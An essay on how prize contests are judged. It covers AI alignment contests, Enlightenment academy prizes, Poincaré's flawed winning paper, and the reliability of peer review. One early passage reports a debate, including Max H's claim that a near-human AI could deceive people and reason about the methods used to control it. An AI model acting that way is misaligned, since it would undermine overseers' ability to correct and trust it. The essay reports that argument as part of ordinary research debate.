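Jaime Sevilla, who had his own reservations about the essay, defended the averaging. He said that geometric means of odds have given the most accurate results in practice when people combine forecasts of complex events, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently. In his view, anyone who answers 0% is not taking the question seriously, and analysts can trim such answers. He added that ordinary averages have the reverse weakness, since if one forecaster in ten says 90%, the average is at least 9% whatever the other nine say.

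Sevilla thought the real mistake was treating a person's answers about different stages as unrelated. Suppose catastrophe requires two stages, and an optimist gives each a 10% chance while a pessimist gives each 90%. Their overall estimates are 1% and 81%. If a model draws the answer for each stage separately, it also creates two imaginary people who each combine one optimistic answer with one pessimistic answer, giving 9%. Adding them lowers the ordinary average from 41% to 25%, and the geometric mean of odds from about 17% to about 13%. Sevilla would have calculated each person's overall estimate before combining the estimates.

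In this example, the choice of average changes the result more than the imaginary people do, so Stein-Perlman had reason to care about it. But forecasters can reasonably disagree about which average to use, whereas nobody in the discussion defended treating the stages as unrelated. Sanders came to agree with Sevilla about which error was worse, and thought it a shame that the argument about averages had distracted people from the rest of the essay. Sevilla doubted that a survey of this kind was strong evidence, no matter how one combined the answers.

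### The winning arguments since 2023

Max H, another entrant, immediately challenged Pope's essay. Pope had argued that people's abilities shot up once they could pass a lot of knowledge from one generation to the next, and that AI training has no equivalent moment ahead of it. Max H replied that an AI near human level might need only a small improvement to deceive people, such as a few insights from papers on psychology and computer security, so the danger does not depend on a dramatic jump. Pope answered that he had considered two ways an AI might improve suddenly and had argued that people could manage both. Max H said that this ignored an AI's ability to think about the methods people were using to control it. He also dismissed evidence from existing systems because they were nowhere near human level, a premise that has become much weaker since 2023.

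Mowshowitz wrote a response to Pope too, after setting up prediction markets on whether reviewing each winning essay would be worth his time. He said he did not expect to review the other four unless he got unusually good feedback.

Two of the winners developed their arguments further. Chow and colleagues turned theirs into an academic paper in November 2023, with new empirical evidence and a somewhat different emphasis. Cohen wrote an updated version of his with Marcus Hutter, an earlier winner of the AI Alignment Prize. This work shows that researchers found the ideas worth pursuing, but not whether the original conclusions were right.

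By October 2026, events had not settled either of the contest's questions, and the first may stay open until 2043. Even a clear answer to the second would be weak evidence of which judges had been right. If AGI arrives and no catastrophe follows, the panellist who gave a 5% chance of catastrophe will have assigned 95% to what happened, and the one who gave 50% will have assigned 50%, so the outcome would favour the first panellist by less than two to one.

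## Academy prize questions from Rousseau to Poincaré

It is too early to say whether the judges of the four AI contests chose well. Learned academies set prize questions on morals, metaphysics and mathematics, and readers have had more than a century, in some cases nearly three, to reassess the academies' verdicts.

### Mottos and sealed envelopes

The Royal Prussian Academy of Sciences in Berlin began holding yearly essay contests in 1744, a practice it copied from Paris. According to Kant in the Classroom's *Academy of Sciences Essay Contests*, the Academy's four classes, one of them for philosophy, took turns setting a question, usually about two years before entries were due. The class that set the question also judged the essays and awarded a medal worth 50 ducats. The Academy printed the winning essay and any runner-up that earned an *accessit*, a certificate of merit.

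Entrants hid their names, usually by writing a motto on the essay and again on a sealed envelope with their name inside, so that judges could match the two after deciding. *1763* (Zweig 2010) includes a letter in which Immanuel Kant identifies his entry by its motto, a line from Lucretius. A merchant had delivered the essay and Kant had a signed receipt for it, but he learned the result from a Berlin newspaper. In 1780 the Academy disqualified four of 42 essays because their authors had revealed their identities.

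An academy could withhold the prize, set the question again, or split the money instead of naming a single winner. Of the 45 Berlin questions on one historian's list, 38 produced a winning essay. Open Philanthropy gave up these options when it promised six prizes in advance.

### Rousseau wins and loses at Dijon

In October 1749 the Academy of Dijon advertised a prize question in a French magazine, asking whether the restoration of the sciences and arts had helped to purify morals. Jean-Jacques Rousseau answered that it had not, and the academy gave him the prize in 1750, even though it existed to promote learning. The essay was his first successful philosophical work, and scholars still consider it one of his most important.

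French academies often set questions that invited eloquence as much as discovery. In 1757 the Dijon academy asked whether it is more useful to study men or books. Café Lumières, a website on the Enlightenment, argues that these contests produced new philosophical ideas because writers thought harder about old rhetorical themes. Judges can reward an essay's rhetoric without agreeing with its argument, so Rousseau's prize is poor evidence that the Dijon academicians thought the arts corrupt people.

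Rousseau entered again in 1754 with a discourse on the origin of inequality, and lost. Many readers now consider that essay greater than his first entry.

### Rival camps in Berlin

The Berlin judges had philosophical loyalties that showed in the results. One camp followed Gottfried Leibniz and Christian Wolff, who thought philosophers could prove things much as mathematicians do. The other included the mathematician Leonhard Euler and the Academy's president, Maupertuis. In 1747 the question was about monads, the simple substances from which Leibniz thought everything is made. The Academy was so divided that all four classes took part in the judging. They gave the prize to an opponent of monads, and Euler later admitted that they had slighted a Leibnizian who should have shared it.

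For 1755 the Academy asked about Alexander Pope's claim that "whatever is, is right", which everyone understood as a question about Leibniz's view that this is the best of all possible worlds. The judges chose an attack on Leibniz. The Academy drew widespread and bitter criticism for awarding the prize to an exceptionally mediocre essay, and Moses Mendelssohn and Gotthold Lessing mocked the affair anonymously in *Pope a Metaphysician!* But the judges did not always favor their own side. In 1751, when the Academy was plainly looking for a critique of Leibniz, a follower of Wolff won.

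The prize question decided in 1763 was whether metaphysical truths, especially the first principles of natural theology and morality, allow proofs as distinct as those of geometry. Entrants who answered no had to explain what kind of certainty these truths have and whether it is enough for complete conviction. Mendelssohn won by arguing that metaphysics can be as certain as geometry, though harder to grasp. Kant, who came second, thought philosophers should stop imitating mathematicians, because a mathematician can create a concept by defining it, whereas a philosopher has to start by analysing the confused concepts people already have.

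Johann Georg Sulzer, who headed the Academy's philosophical class at the time, was a Wolffian, and Mendelssohn's answer was more Wolffian than Kant's. That is some reason to suspect the verdict, though the Academy also gave Kant an accessit (honorable mention) and printed his essay beside Mendelssohn's. Kant has since overtaken Mendelssohn in standing. Walford and Meerbote's English *Abridgement of Moses Mendelssohn's prize-winning essay* (2014) appears as an appendix to a volume of Kant's works.

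Better figures survive for the 1780 contest, in which the Academy, pressed by Frederick the Great, asked whether it is useful to deceive the people. After disqualifications, 33 essays remained, of which 20 answered no and 13 yes. The judges called four of the "no" essays (20%) and seven of the "yes" essays (54%) good. If they had drawn eleven essays at random, at least seven would have been "yes" essays only about one time in twenty. Perhaps they hoped to please the king, or perhaps the less popular answer attracted more careful writers. They split the prize between one essay on each side, which spared them from endorsing either answer.

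The Academy split the prize again for its question about what real progress metaphysics had made in Germany since Leibniz and Wolff. Only Johann Christoph Schwab had entered by the deadline of January 1792, so the Academy doubled the prize and extended the deadline to June 1795. More than thirty essays arrived. Schwab, a Wolffian who had worked on an anti-Kantian magazine, received half the money. Karl Leonhard Reinhold, who had made his name by popularising Kant, got a quarter, and so did Johann Heinrich Abicht. Several academicians had by then written papers criticising Kant, so the larger share went to the entrant whose view was nearest to theirs. Kant drafted an answer but never sent it. Scholars now study that draft, as one of his last reflections on whether metaphysics is possible, much more than they study the three winning essays.

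### The only entry

The Royal Danish Society asked, roughly, whether the foundation of morals lies in an idea of morality that people find directly in their own consciousness or in some other source of knowledge. Arthur Schopenhauer, the only entrant, argued in an essay submitted in 1839 that morality rests on compassion.

The Society refused Schopenhauer the prize in January 1840. It said he had missed the main point of the question, because he had treated the connection between ethics and metaphysics in what amounted to an appendix. It also found his case for compassion unconvincing and complained that his remarks about several eminent recent philosophers gave serious offence. He had been especially rude about Hegel.

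A year earlier, a Norwegian academy had awarded a prize to his essay on whether people can prove free will from self-consciousness. He published both essays in 1841, labelled one "crowned" and the other "not crowned", and argued in the preface that the Danes had misunderstood their own question. The rejected essay now counts as one of his major works on ethics.

The complaint about manners has no bearing on whether he was right. The complaint about relevance might be fair, but that depends on what the question meant, and the judges had written the question themselves. They also had no other entry to compare it with, so they had to decide whether the essay was good enough in itself. The Berlin Academy had faced the same difficulty in 1792 and avoided it by waiting for more essays.

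### Poincaré's winning error

King Oscar II of Sweden and Norway sponsored a mathematics prize to mark his 60th birthday in January 1889. Gösta Mittag-Leffler, a Stockholm professor who edited the journal *Acta Mathematica*, organised the competition. *Poincare and the Three Body Problem* (Barrow-Green, 1993) reconstructs the judging from the judges' letters. The original plan was for five judges from different countries. The mathematician Sonya Kovalevskaya warned Mittag-Leffler that the famous men he had in mind would never agree on the merits of a paper, least of all by post. He settled for himself and two mathematicians he had studied under, Karl Weierstrass in Berlin and Charles Hermite in Paris.

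The competition had four questions. Rågstedt's *From Order to Chaos* gives the wording of the one Henri Poincaré chose, which concerns any number of bodies that attract each other by Newton's law and never collide. Entrants had to write each body's position as an infinite series of known functions of time, and the series had to converge uniformly. Roughly, this means that with enough terms, the sum stays as close as anyone likes to the true position throughout the whole period. Weierstrass hoped the answer would help show whether the solar system is stable.

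The rules required a motto and a sealed envelope. Poincaré wrote the motto, forgot the envelope and enclosed a signed letter. The mistake made little difference, because he had already told Mittag-Leffler that he meant to enter and the judges knew his earlier work. Hermite, who had taught him, admitted that he had set one of the other questions with Poincaré in mind.

Twelve entries had arrived by June 1888, and by early July Mittag-Leffler was telling Weierstrass that Poincaré should win. Understanding the paper took much longer. Hermite complained that Poincaré left large gaps in his reasoning and, when a colleague asked him to fill them, would only say that it was so. Mittag-Leffler wrote to Poincaré for explanations and received 93 pages of notes, which lengthened the paper by more than half. Weierstrass had misgivings about this contact. He thought the author should make additions after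 the award, during editing, and should acknowledge them.

Poincaré had not answered the question, but had mostly studied a simplified case with three bodies, one of them too light to affect the other two. Weierstrass said so in his short report, but judged that "its publication will inaugurate a new era in the history of celestial mechanics". Poincaré received the gold medal and 2,500 crowns. The judges rewarded work they thought more valuable than a direct answer, whereas the Danish judges had held Schopenhauer to the question.

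In July 1889 Edvard Phragmén, who was editing Poincaré's paper for the journal, began asking about passages he could not follow, wanting to know why certain infinite series converged. While working on his replies, Poincaré discovered a serious mistake in a different part of the paper, and at the end of November he telegraphed Mittag-Leffler to stop the printing. *Poincaré Work on Celestial Mechanics* (2022) dates the discovery to July, but only the questions began then. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) gives Phragmén some of the credit for what followed, which seems fair, although Poincaré found the error.

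Poincaré's mistake concerned paths close to an unstable repeating orbit. Some of these paths approach the orbit, and others move away. In the space of all possible positions and velocities, each group forms a surface. Poincaré had assumed that the two surfaces join into one closed surface. No path can cross such a surface, so a body that starts inside it would stay inside forever, and the system would be stable. In fact the surfaces can cross each other, and if they cross once, they cross infinitely many times. In the resulting tangle, a tiny difference in a body's starting point can completely change its path. Mathematicians now call this chaos, and the corrected paper contains the first mathematical description of it.

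Poincaré asked whether he still deserved the prize. Mittag-Leffler stood by him but was desperate to keep the mistake quiet. He recalled the copies in circulation, had the edition destroyed, and advised Poincaré to say as little as possible about the error in his new introduction. Poincaré paid over 3,500 crowns for the wasted printing, about 1,000 more than he had won. Hermite heard the truth at once, but Weierstrass, who was ill, learned how serious the problem was only when rumours reached Berlin. The judges' general report needed no correction because it contained so little mathematical detail that it fitted the new paper equally well. Weierstrass had also promised a full report and called it extremely fortunate that he had never finished it.

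Poincaré submitted the revised paper in January 1890, and it appeared at the end of that year. He kept his old motto, that the stars will never cross their appointed bounds, and in the introduction he thanked Phragmén for drawing his attention to "a delicate point".

### Why somebody could find the mistake

Phragmén could ask whether a series converged without an opinion about the solar system. He and Poincaré also agreed that only a proof would count as an answer. When Poincaré saw that his surfaces could cross, he gave up the stability result himself, although it had just made him famous.

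Philosophers agree less firmly than mathematicians about when an objection succeeds. The Danish judges told Schopenhauer that compassion was an inadequate foundation for ethics, and he replied that they had not understood the task. Neither side could produce anything like the crossing surfaces, which any competent mathematician would have had to accept. Philosophers do sometimes catch each other in a contradiction or a bad inference, but an author can usually defend a disputed premise or choice of concept, and later readers may go on disagreeing about it for centuries. Euler admitted only that the judges of the 1747 contest had been unfair to an entrant, which left the existence of monads as disputed as before.

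Even in mathematics, three of Europe's leading analysts missed an error in Poincaré's winning entry. It came to light ten months after the award because a young editor insisted on following every step. Specialists could also disagree about the standard of proof. The astronomer Hugo Gyldén claimed that he had already published Poincaré's main results and insisted that his own series converged. Poincaré thought they probably did not. According to Barrow-Green, Poincaré saw the quarrel partly as a clash between astronomers and mathematicians, who meant different things by "proof" and "convergence".

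Most AI alignment entries are closer to Schopenhauer's case, but an organiser could still copy the part that worked by having someone with no stake in the verdict check each winning entry line by line before publication, and requiring the author to respond. This would catch gaps in the reasoning, though probably not a mistaken premise that everyone involved shares.

### A modern contest with many raters

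The Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), which supports research on the foundations of physics, still runs essay contests on open questions and lets the contestants help choose the finalists. Scientific American's *It from Bit or Bit from It?* describes an earlier round in which a community ranking produced the shortlist for an official panel, and FQxI's *How Quantum is Life?* (2025) details the current procedure.

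Authors compete under random names that combine an animal and a colour. Authors, the institute's members and about five expert readers rate essays from 1 to 10, and all their ratings count equally. Every author must rate three randomly assigned essays or lose the chance to become a finalist. Raters must briefly justify each score, and nobody sees the scores until the finalists are known. The public can only "like" an essay. The 30 highest-rated essays become finalists, provided each has at least ten ratings, and the judges can add up to 15 more. A confidential panel of experts then picks the winners and may leave any prize unawarded.

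The panel looks for essays that are relevant, interesting, rigorously argued and accessible. None of these criteria asks whether the conclusion is true.

The arrangement spreads the reading over many people, but the raters are also competitors, who gain if a rival does badly. FQxI bans vote trading and mass down-voting, and it keeps the written justifications in case someone alleges fraud. The threshold of ten ratings also puts late entries at a disadvantage. If every author rates only the three assigned essays, each essay gets an average of three ratings from authors and at most two from expert readers. The other five have to come from volunteers, who may have months to find an early essay but, FQxI warns, could have as little as a day to find a late one. The judges' 15 extra places are therefore important, because they give a good essay with few readers another way to reach the panel.

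### Later reputation as a check on judges

Judged by later reputation, the academies did well with Rousseau in 1750 and with Poincaré, but badly with Rousseau in 1754 and with Schopenhauer, and perhaps with Kant in 1763. These cases are very weak evidence of how often academies were right, because people retell them for the famous names. Berlin's questions usually drew about a dozen entries, so 45 questions would have produced about 500 essays. Most of the entrants are now obscure, including most of the winners, ten of whom were Lutheran pastors. A bad decision becomes well known only if the loser becomes famous for something else or publishes the essay anyway, so probably nobody knows if the judges overlooked a brilliant essay by someone who never wrote another.

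Reputation also belongs to authors more than to single essays. Fugate, in *The Role of Experience in Kant's Prize Essay*, says that Kant's entry deserves attention because it contains his first published attempt to establish a proper method for metaphysics. That is a good reason to read it today, but the judges of 1763 were reading an anonymous essay and could not know what its author would write twenty years later.

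Prizes also help create reputations. A colleague of Poincaré's said that the public first learned his name through King Oscar's prize, and the Dijon award did something similar for Rousseau. When later readers agree with a panel's choice, it may be partly because the prize led them to read the winner.

Still, later work can reveal a mistake about what was worth rewarding. Between 1907 and 1912, the Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman found a convergent series for three bodies, very nearly what the 1885 question had asked for. His series converges too slowly for practical calculation and gives no insight into how the bodies move. Mathematicians built far more on Poincaré's incomplete answer, so the judges were wise not to insist on exactly what their question asked for.

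The criticism of the 1755 prize is better evidence than most of the famous stories, because contemporaries called the winning essay mediocre before they knew who would become famous. A fairer test of academy judging would be to have new experts judge the essays from an ordinary contest with the names removed. The 1780 question on deceiving the people would suit this well, since all its essays have been in print since 2007. The new verdicts would show how much the result had depended on who was judging, though not which essays were right. Some modern scientific conferences have measured this dependence with their own submissions.

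## How often a second panel would choose different winners

Schukraft said that a different panel could reasonably have picked other winners in the AI Worldviews Contest, and he added in the discussion that even other Open Philanthropy employees might have chosen differently. He did not estimate how many of the six winners would have changed, and we can't tell from the contest because only one panel judged it. But the organisers of a large conference have twice sent the same papers to two committees, and researchers have collected many independent scores for the same grant applications.

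### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 the programme chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and gave each one to two committees that worked separately (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). The 2021 chairs did the same with more papers and did not tell the committees that a second copy existed (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

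| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that went to two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Same figure if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.586 |

In 2021 each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers. Two committees accepting that share at random would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of them. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that. They agreed mostly on what to reject. A paper accepted by one committee had roughly an even chance of being accepted by the other.

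The two 2021 committees agreed least about which papers were best. One recommended 29 papers for talks or short "spotlight" presentations and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists, and about one would have been by chance. These recommendations are the closest thing at NeurIPS to a prize, since they went to about 3% of the papers, and the Worldviews Contest paid about 4% of its entrants.

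Grant reviewers show a similar pattern. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap would appear even if the reviewers were careless, because reviewers who each fund only a few applications will agree to reject most of the others. But prizes depend on decisions about the top entries, so contest organisers should be more concerned about the lower figure.

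Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the people who had overseen the split decisions what the other committee had written. In 48% of the responses, they called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. They stood by their own committee in 45% and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. Sometimes one committee had found a wrong proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

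Reviewers often seem to miss problems. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, broke the 2021 reviews into individual criticisms and other claims. Only 34.3% of one committee's claims also appeared in the other's reviews, and 81% of the issues were each raised by only one reviewer. A language model then checked the concrete claims against the papers and judged that the papers clearly refuted 18.2% of them, though some of those may have been fair before the authors revised their work.

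The 2021 experiment probably exaggerates the disagreement a little. Some authors replied carefully to the committee that liked their paper and neglected the other. For 50 papers, authors left comments only for the committee with the higher scores, which may have made the two committees disagree more.

Nobody has repeated the experiment at this scale since, but Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated the same disagreement rate from public scores at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Huang fitted a statistical model that separates a paper's quality from reviewers' noise, then simulated two committees for each paper. For 2017 to 2025, the simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, it estimated 21.9% disagreement, but the actual rate was 26.6%, so the ICLR estimates are probably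 somewhat low.

### What averaging several judges can do

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which independent judges give the same entries the same scores. Researchers often express it as the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between entries. A value of 1 means the scores depend only on the entry, and 0 means they depend only on the judge and chance.

Suppose one judge's reliability is 0.3. Of every 100 units of variation, 30 come from the entries and 70 from the judge's tastes, mood and oversights. If three judges score every entry and the organiser averages their scores, the 30 units remain. The 70 shrink to 70/3, or about 23, because independent errors partly cancel. The average therefore has a reliability of 30/53.3, or about 0.56. The general rule for k judges is the Spearman–Brown formula:

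r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here r is the reliability of one judge's scores and r_k is the reliability of the average of k judges' scores. Each added judge improves reliability by less than the one before. With r = 0.3, it takes seven judges to reach 0.75, which researchers often treat as the threshold for good reliability, and 21 to reach 0.9.

Real judges are often less reliable than that. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used data from 412 scientists who had scored 48 grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with about 26 scientists reading each proposal. They estimated that averaging three scientists' scores for overall merit gives a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 takes 12 scientists. By the formula, the reliability of one reviewer was about 0.08. However, all 48 proposals eventually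 won funding, some after revision, and entries that differ little in quality are harder to score consistently.

The newest large study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), found somewhat higher reliability in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single reviewer's score ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and that of the average score from three to five reviewers ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. The funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

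NeurIPS reviewers seem about as reliable as the Norwegian ones. If three reviewers' average scores correlate at 0.55 with those of three others, the formula implies a reliability of about 0.29 for each reviewer. Cortes and Lawrence's estimate was higher, at 0.5. Their model divided each score into the paper's quality, the reviewer's general strictness and the reviewer's opinion of that paper, and they attributed half of the variation left after removing strictness to the paper's quality. They considered this consistent with the correlation of 0.55, but averages of three such reviewers should correlate at 0.75. The gap probably arose because reviewers on the same committee read each other's comments and moved their scores closer together, which made them look more reliable than they were.

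When panellists discuss entries before voting, their agreement can mislead organisers into thinking another panel would choose the same winners. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) compared several panels that scored the same applications, measuring agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so one panel's scores were no guide to another's. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, concluded that an application's outcome seemed to depend more on its reviewer than on the research it proposed.

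Discussion also changed little at ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile. Panels used to meet to discuss proposals for observing time, but applicants now rank one another's proposals without meeting. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) compares the two systems across more than 20,000 proposals. Reviewers' rankings were only 8.7% less spread out after panel discussion than under the new system.

### Errors that judges share

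The Spearman–Brown formula only works for errors that differ from judge to judge. Suppose every judge on a panel overrates confident writing by one point, and each also makes an independent random error of typically two points. The expected squared error of their average is

1² + 2²/k

which is 5 for one judge, 2 for four judges and 1.04 for a hundred. Nearly all that remains is the shared error. The judges' scores would also look extremely reliable, because they would all overrate the same entries.

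Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by counting their references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Something a little like this may happen with grants. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, and suspected that the reviewers were counting publications and past grants. The same concern applies to panels of language models, which *APRES* (2026) found more consistent than human committees, especially when the models came from one family.

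Efforts to reduce random error can increase the error that reviewers share. Liu and colleagues propose giving all reviewers a checklist of common problems. A checklist makes reviewers notice more of the same things, so their scores vary less, but it may also draw their attention away from problems that are not on it. It helps only if the fall in variance is larger than the square of the bias it adds. In a trial with 20 people, a checklist cut the error in ranking papers from 0.48 to 0.22. But the researchers measured error against NeurIPS reviewers' ranking, so a mistake those reviewers shared would have counted as correct. The Alignment Research Center's published list of counterexamples was similar to a checklist and probably involved the same trade-off.

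Later events can sometimes expose a shared error, but only roughly. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been better at identifying poor papers than good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, and acceptance narrows the range of scores, which weakens any correlation. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who has to rank the best entries.

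### Judges against voters

Forum votes may be a poor substitute for a second panel. Before its AI contest, the Future Fund ran a competition for project ideas, and a participant compared the awards with readers' votes. None of the winning ideas that readers could vote on was among the 75 highest-scoring entries, and 86 public entries that won nothing scored higher than the lowest-scoring winner.

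The comparison is much weaker than it looks. Three of the six winners had submitted privately, so readers could not vote for them, and one of the other three winning entries became public two weeks after the deadline. Early entries had longer to collect votes, and well-known authors may have attracted more votes. Eight of the nine public honourable mentions were in the top 75, so the judges did not simply ignore or reverse popular opinion, although, as the participant noted, they may have chosen some of those entries because they were popular.

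Two or three winners are too few to tell whether the judges or the voters chose better. The case mostly shows that votes are a poor substitute for a second panel when voters can see the author's name and the current score.

### What alignment contests could measure

None of the four alignment contests published scores from two independent panels, so we can only infer how consistent their judging was. If a second Worldviews panel's scores had correlated with the first's at 0.586, as at NeurIPS in 2021, and both sets of scores had followed a bell curve, the two panels' top six essays out of 135 would have had fewer than two in common on average. If the panels had agreed on their top six only as much as the NeurIPS committees agreed on their top tier, they would usually have shared one essay or none.

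Panels might agree more often in these contests than at NeurIPS. Anyone could enter, so the entries probably varied more in quality than NeurIPS papers do, and obvious differences are easier to agree on. That would help mainly with screening, since finalists are much more alike. Contests with a small panel could also have the same people read every entry, so that no entrant would be disadvantaged by getting a stricter judge than others. But Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Most came from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications.

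Other evidence points to less agreement. In the Norwegian data, reviewers disagreed most about the humanities and least about mathematics and natural science, although nearly all of that comparison comes from one funder. Reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge also disagreed about 15% more than the average, contrary to what the researchers had predicted. Alignment contests asked specialists to judge arguments, often without a proof or an experiment. Open Philanthropy's belief-change test added another source of variation, the judges' prior beliefs. The figure for a second panel's overlap could therefore be lower than the NeurIPS one, and I would not expect it to be much higher<br>

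for the top prizes.

Organisers could find out with little extra work. Judges could record their scores before discussing an entry, and the organisers could publish the reliability of those scores without naming anyone. If eight judges read all 24 finalists, the organisers could divide them at random into two groups of four and compare each group's top six essays before the whole panel met. Huang used a similar split to check the ICLR estimates. If the two groups' average scores correlated at 0.5, the formula would put the reliability of all eight together at about 0.67. A single split would give a noisy estimate, but averaging over many splits would make better use of the same scores.

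Screening needs a different check, because the finalists don't include entries that screeners wrongly rejected. The AI Alignment Awards, for example, could have sent 30 randomly chosen rejects to one of the final judges. At 500 words each, they would have taken about an hour to read, not counting attachments. If a tenth of all rejects had deserved to go through, a sample of 30 would have had a more than 95% chance of including at least one of them.

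Neither check would detect an error that all the judges share, which was the concern behind the dispute over Open Philanthropy's in-house panel. To detect one, an organiser would have to give the same finalists to outside judges with different views and training. NeurIPS accepted any paper that either committee wanted unless the other had found a fatal flaw, which added 92 papers to the 2021 conference. An organiser with some money in reserve could apply the same rule to essays that only the outside judges chose.

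## Dividing the money when no entry solves the problem

The NeurIPS committees agreed fairly well about which papers to reject and poorly about which were best. How much that kind of disagreement matters in a contest depends on how the organisers divide the money. They can pay $25,000 more for the sixth-best essay than for the seventh, or pay the same for both. They also have to decide what to pay for an incomplete answer. Nobody solved ELK or the shutdown problem, so most of the money in those contests went to partial credit, or payment for progress short of a solution.

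### Four payout rules

Under the simplest rule, the organiser pays one sum for a solution and nothing for anything less, so the judges only decide whether an entry solves the problem. Rejecting a real solution would be the worst mistake, but judges of an open problem seldom see one. They are much more likely to accept a false solution. If judges mistook 1% of failed proposals for solutions, about two of the 197 ELK proposals would have won, and other researchers might have stopped working on a problem that was still open.

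Open Philanthropy promised six ranked prizes in its AI Worldviews Contest, so its judges had to put the best essays in order but never had to say whether any of them was good enough. With ranked prizes like these, swapping two neighboring essays moves the most money at the last paid place. Swapping the sixth-best essay with the seventh moves $25,000, while swapping the second with the third moves $12,500. Open Philanthropy could have split the same $225,000 into six equal prizes of $37,500. The judges would then not have had to rank the winners, but swapping the sixth and seventh essays would have moved $37,500.

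Under a threshold rule, the organiser pays every entry that clears a bar, as the Alignment Research Center did when it promised $5,000 for any ELK proposal that survived its listed counterexamples. The judges assess each entry separately, and a single undeserved award costs only $5,000. Setting the bar too low costs more because many undeserving entries can pass. If another tenth of the ELK proposals had passed, the Center would have owed about $98,500 more. An entrant who narrowly misses the bar also loses a lot for a small difference in quality. The Center's $1,000 honourable mentions reduced this loss slightly. Under the Future Fund's thresholds for changing its mind, a near miss could have cost an entrant $500,000.

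Finally, organisers can let judges choose the size of each prize. The judges must then decide both whether an entry deserves money and how it compares with the others. The worst mistake they can make is to pay very different sums for similar work.

Most organisers mix these rules. The Alignment Research Center set a minimum prize of $5,000 and let its judges award more. They gave $250,000 to 32 proposals, not counting honourable mentions. The minimum prizes took up $160,000, and the judges could divide the other $90,000 as they chose. In the first round, the Center awarded only three amounts, $5,000, $10,000 and $20,000.

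Six of the seven main prizes in the AI Alignment Awards were $1,000 more than a multiple of $5,000. The old rules, which a reader quoted under *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, may explain why. They offered $1,000 for reaching the second round and at least $5,000 for a final prize. If the organisers added the two together, the judges were choosing between final prizes of $5,000, $10,000 and $15,000. That wouldn't explain the seventh prize, Paul de Font-Reaulx's $5,000.

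### Two tiers or four

Suppose a judge thinks an entry deserves either $5,000 or $20,000 and considers the two equally likely. If those are the only prizes on offer, the judge has an even chance of being wrong by $15,000. If the judge can pay $12,500 instead, the error will be $7,500 in either case. The average error is the same, but the largest possible error is half as big.

Extra tiers look less attractive when there are many entries. For example, 30 entries might deserve prizes spread evenly between $5,000 and $20,000, with a judge's estimate of each randomly $1,000 too high or too low.

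With two tiers, the judge pays $20,000 for any entry that seems worth more than $12,500. On average, four entries lie within $1,000 of that line, and the judge puts two of them in the wrong tier. Each of those two entries gets $15,000 too much or too little, compared with what a perfect judge using the same tiers would have paid.

Tiers at $5,000, $10,000, $15,000 and $20,000 have three dividing lines between them. Now 12 entries lie close to a line and the judge puts six in the wrong tier, but each mistake shifts an award by only $5,000. The mistakes add up to $30,000 in both cases.

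Adding prize tiers reduces rounding but not the total effect of the judge's errors. With two tiers, even a perfect judge has to pay either $5,000 or $20,000 for an entry worth $12,000. The average gap between what an entry deserves and what a perfect judge pays is $3,750 with two tiers and $1,250 with four. But with four tiers, the judges face three times as many close decisions, and more entrants can reasonably complain that they just missed a higher prize.

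Extra tiers do little good when judges are less reliable. If each estimate were off by $5,000, the judge would put about five in six entries in the wrong tier with four tiers, compared with one in three with two. Reviewers agree poorly about the best grant applications and papers, so I doubt most panels can use more than two or three tiers well.

The example also assumes that every entry has a correct price. Nobody knows what half a solution to ELK is worth, so organisers cannot measure these errors in a real contest. But they can ask two judges to propose a sum separately and see how far apart the sums are.

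### Top prizes that nobody won

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which Sam Bowman and Ethan Perez helped run in 2022, was a contest to find important tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* offered a $100,000 grand prize, up to five second prizes of $20,000 each and up to ten third prizes of $5,000 each.

One winning task described bets and asked whether the person had decided wisely. In one example, David had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he happened to win. It was a bad bet, but larger models were more likely to label it wise, because the good bets had won and the bad ones had lost in all the examples they had just been given. The judges could measure how much accuracy fell as models got larger, but they had no answer key for deciding how much that mattered.

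The Inverse Scaling Prize awarded four third prizes from 43 entries in its first round. The organisers thought many of the rejected entries might deserve a prize after revision, and they let entrants revise and resubmit them. Offering another chance instead of a small cheque is an inexpensive way to give a promising but flawed entry partial credit. It also lets judges postpone a borderline decision until they have better evidence.

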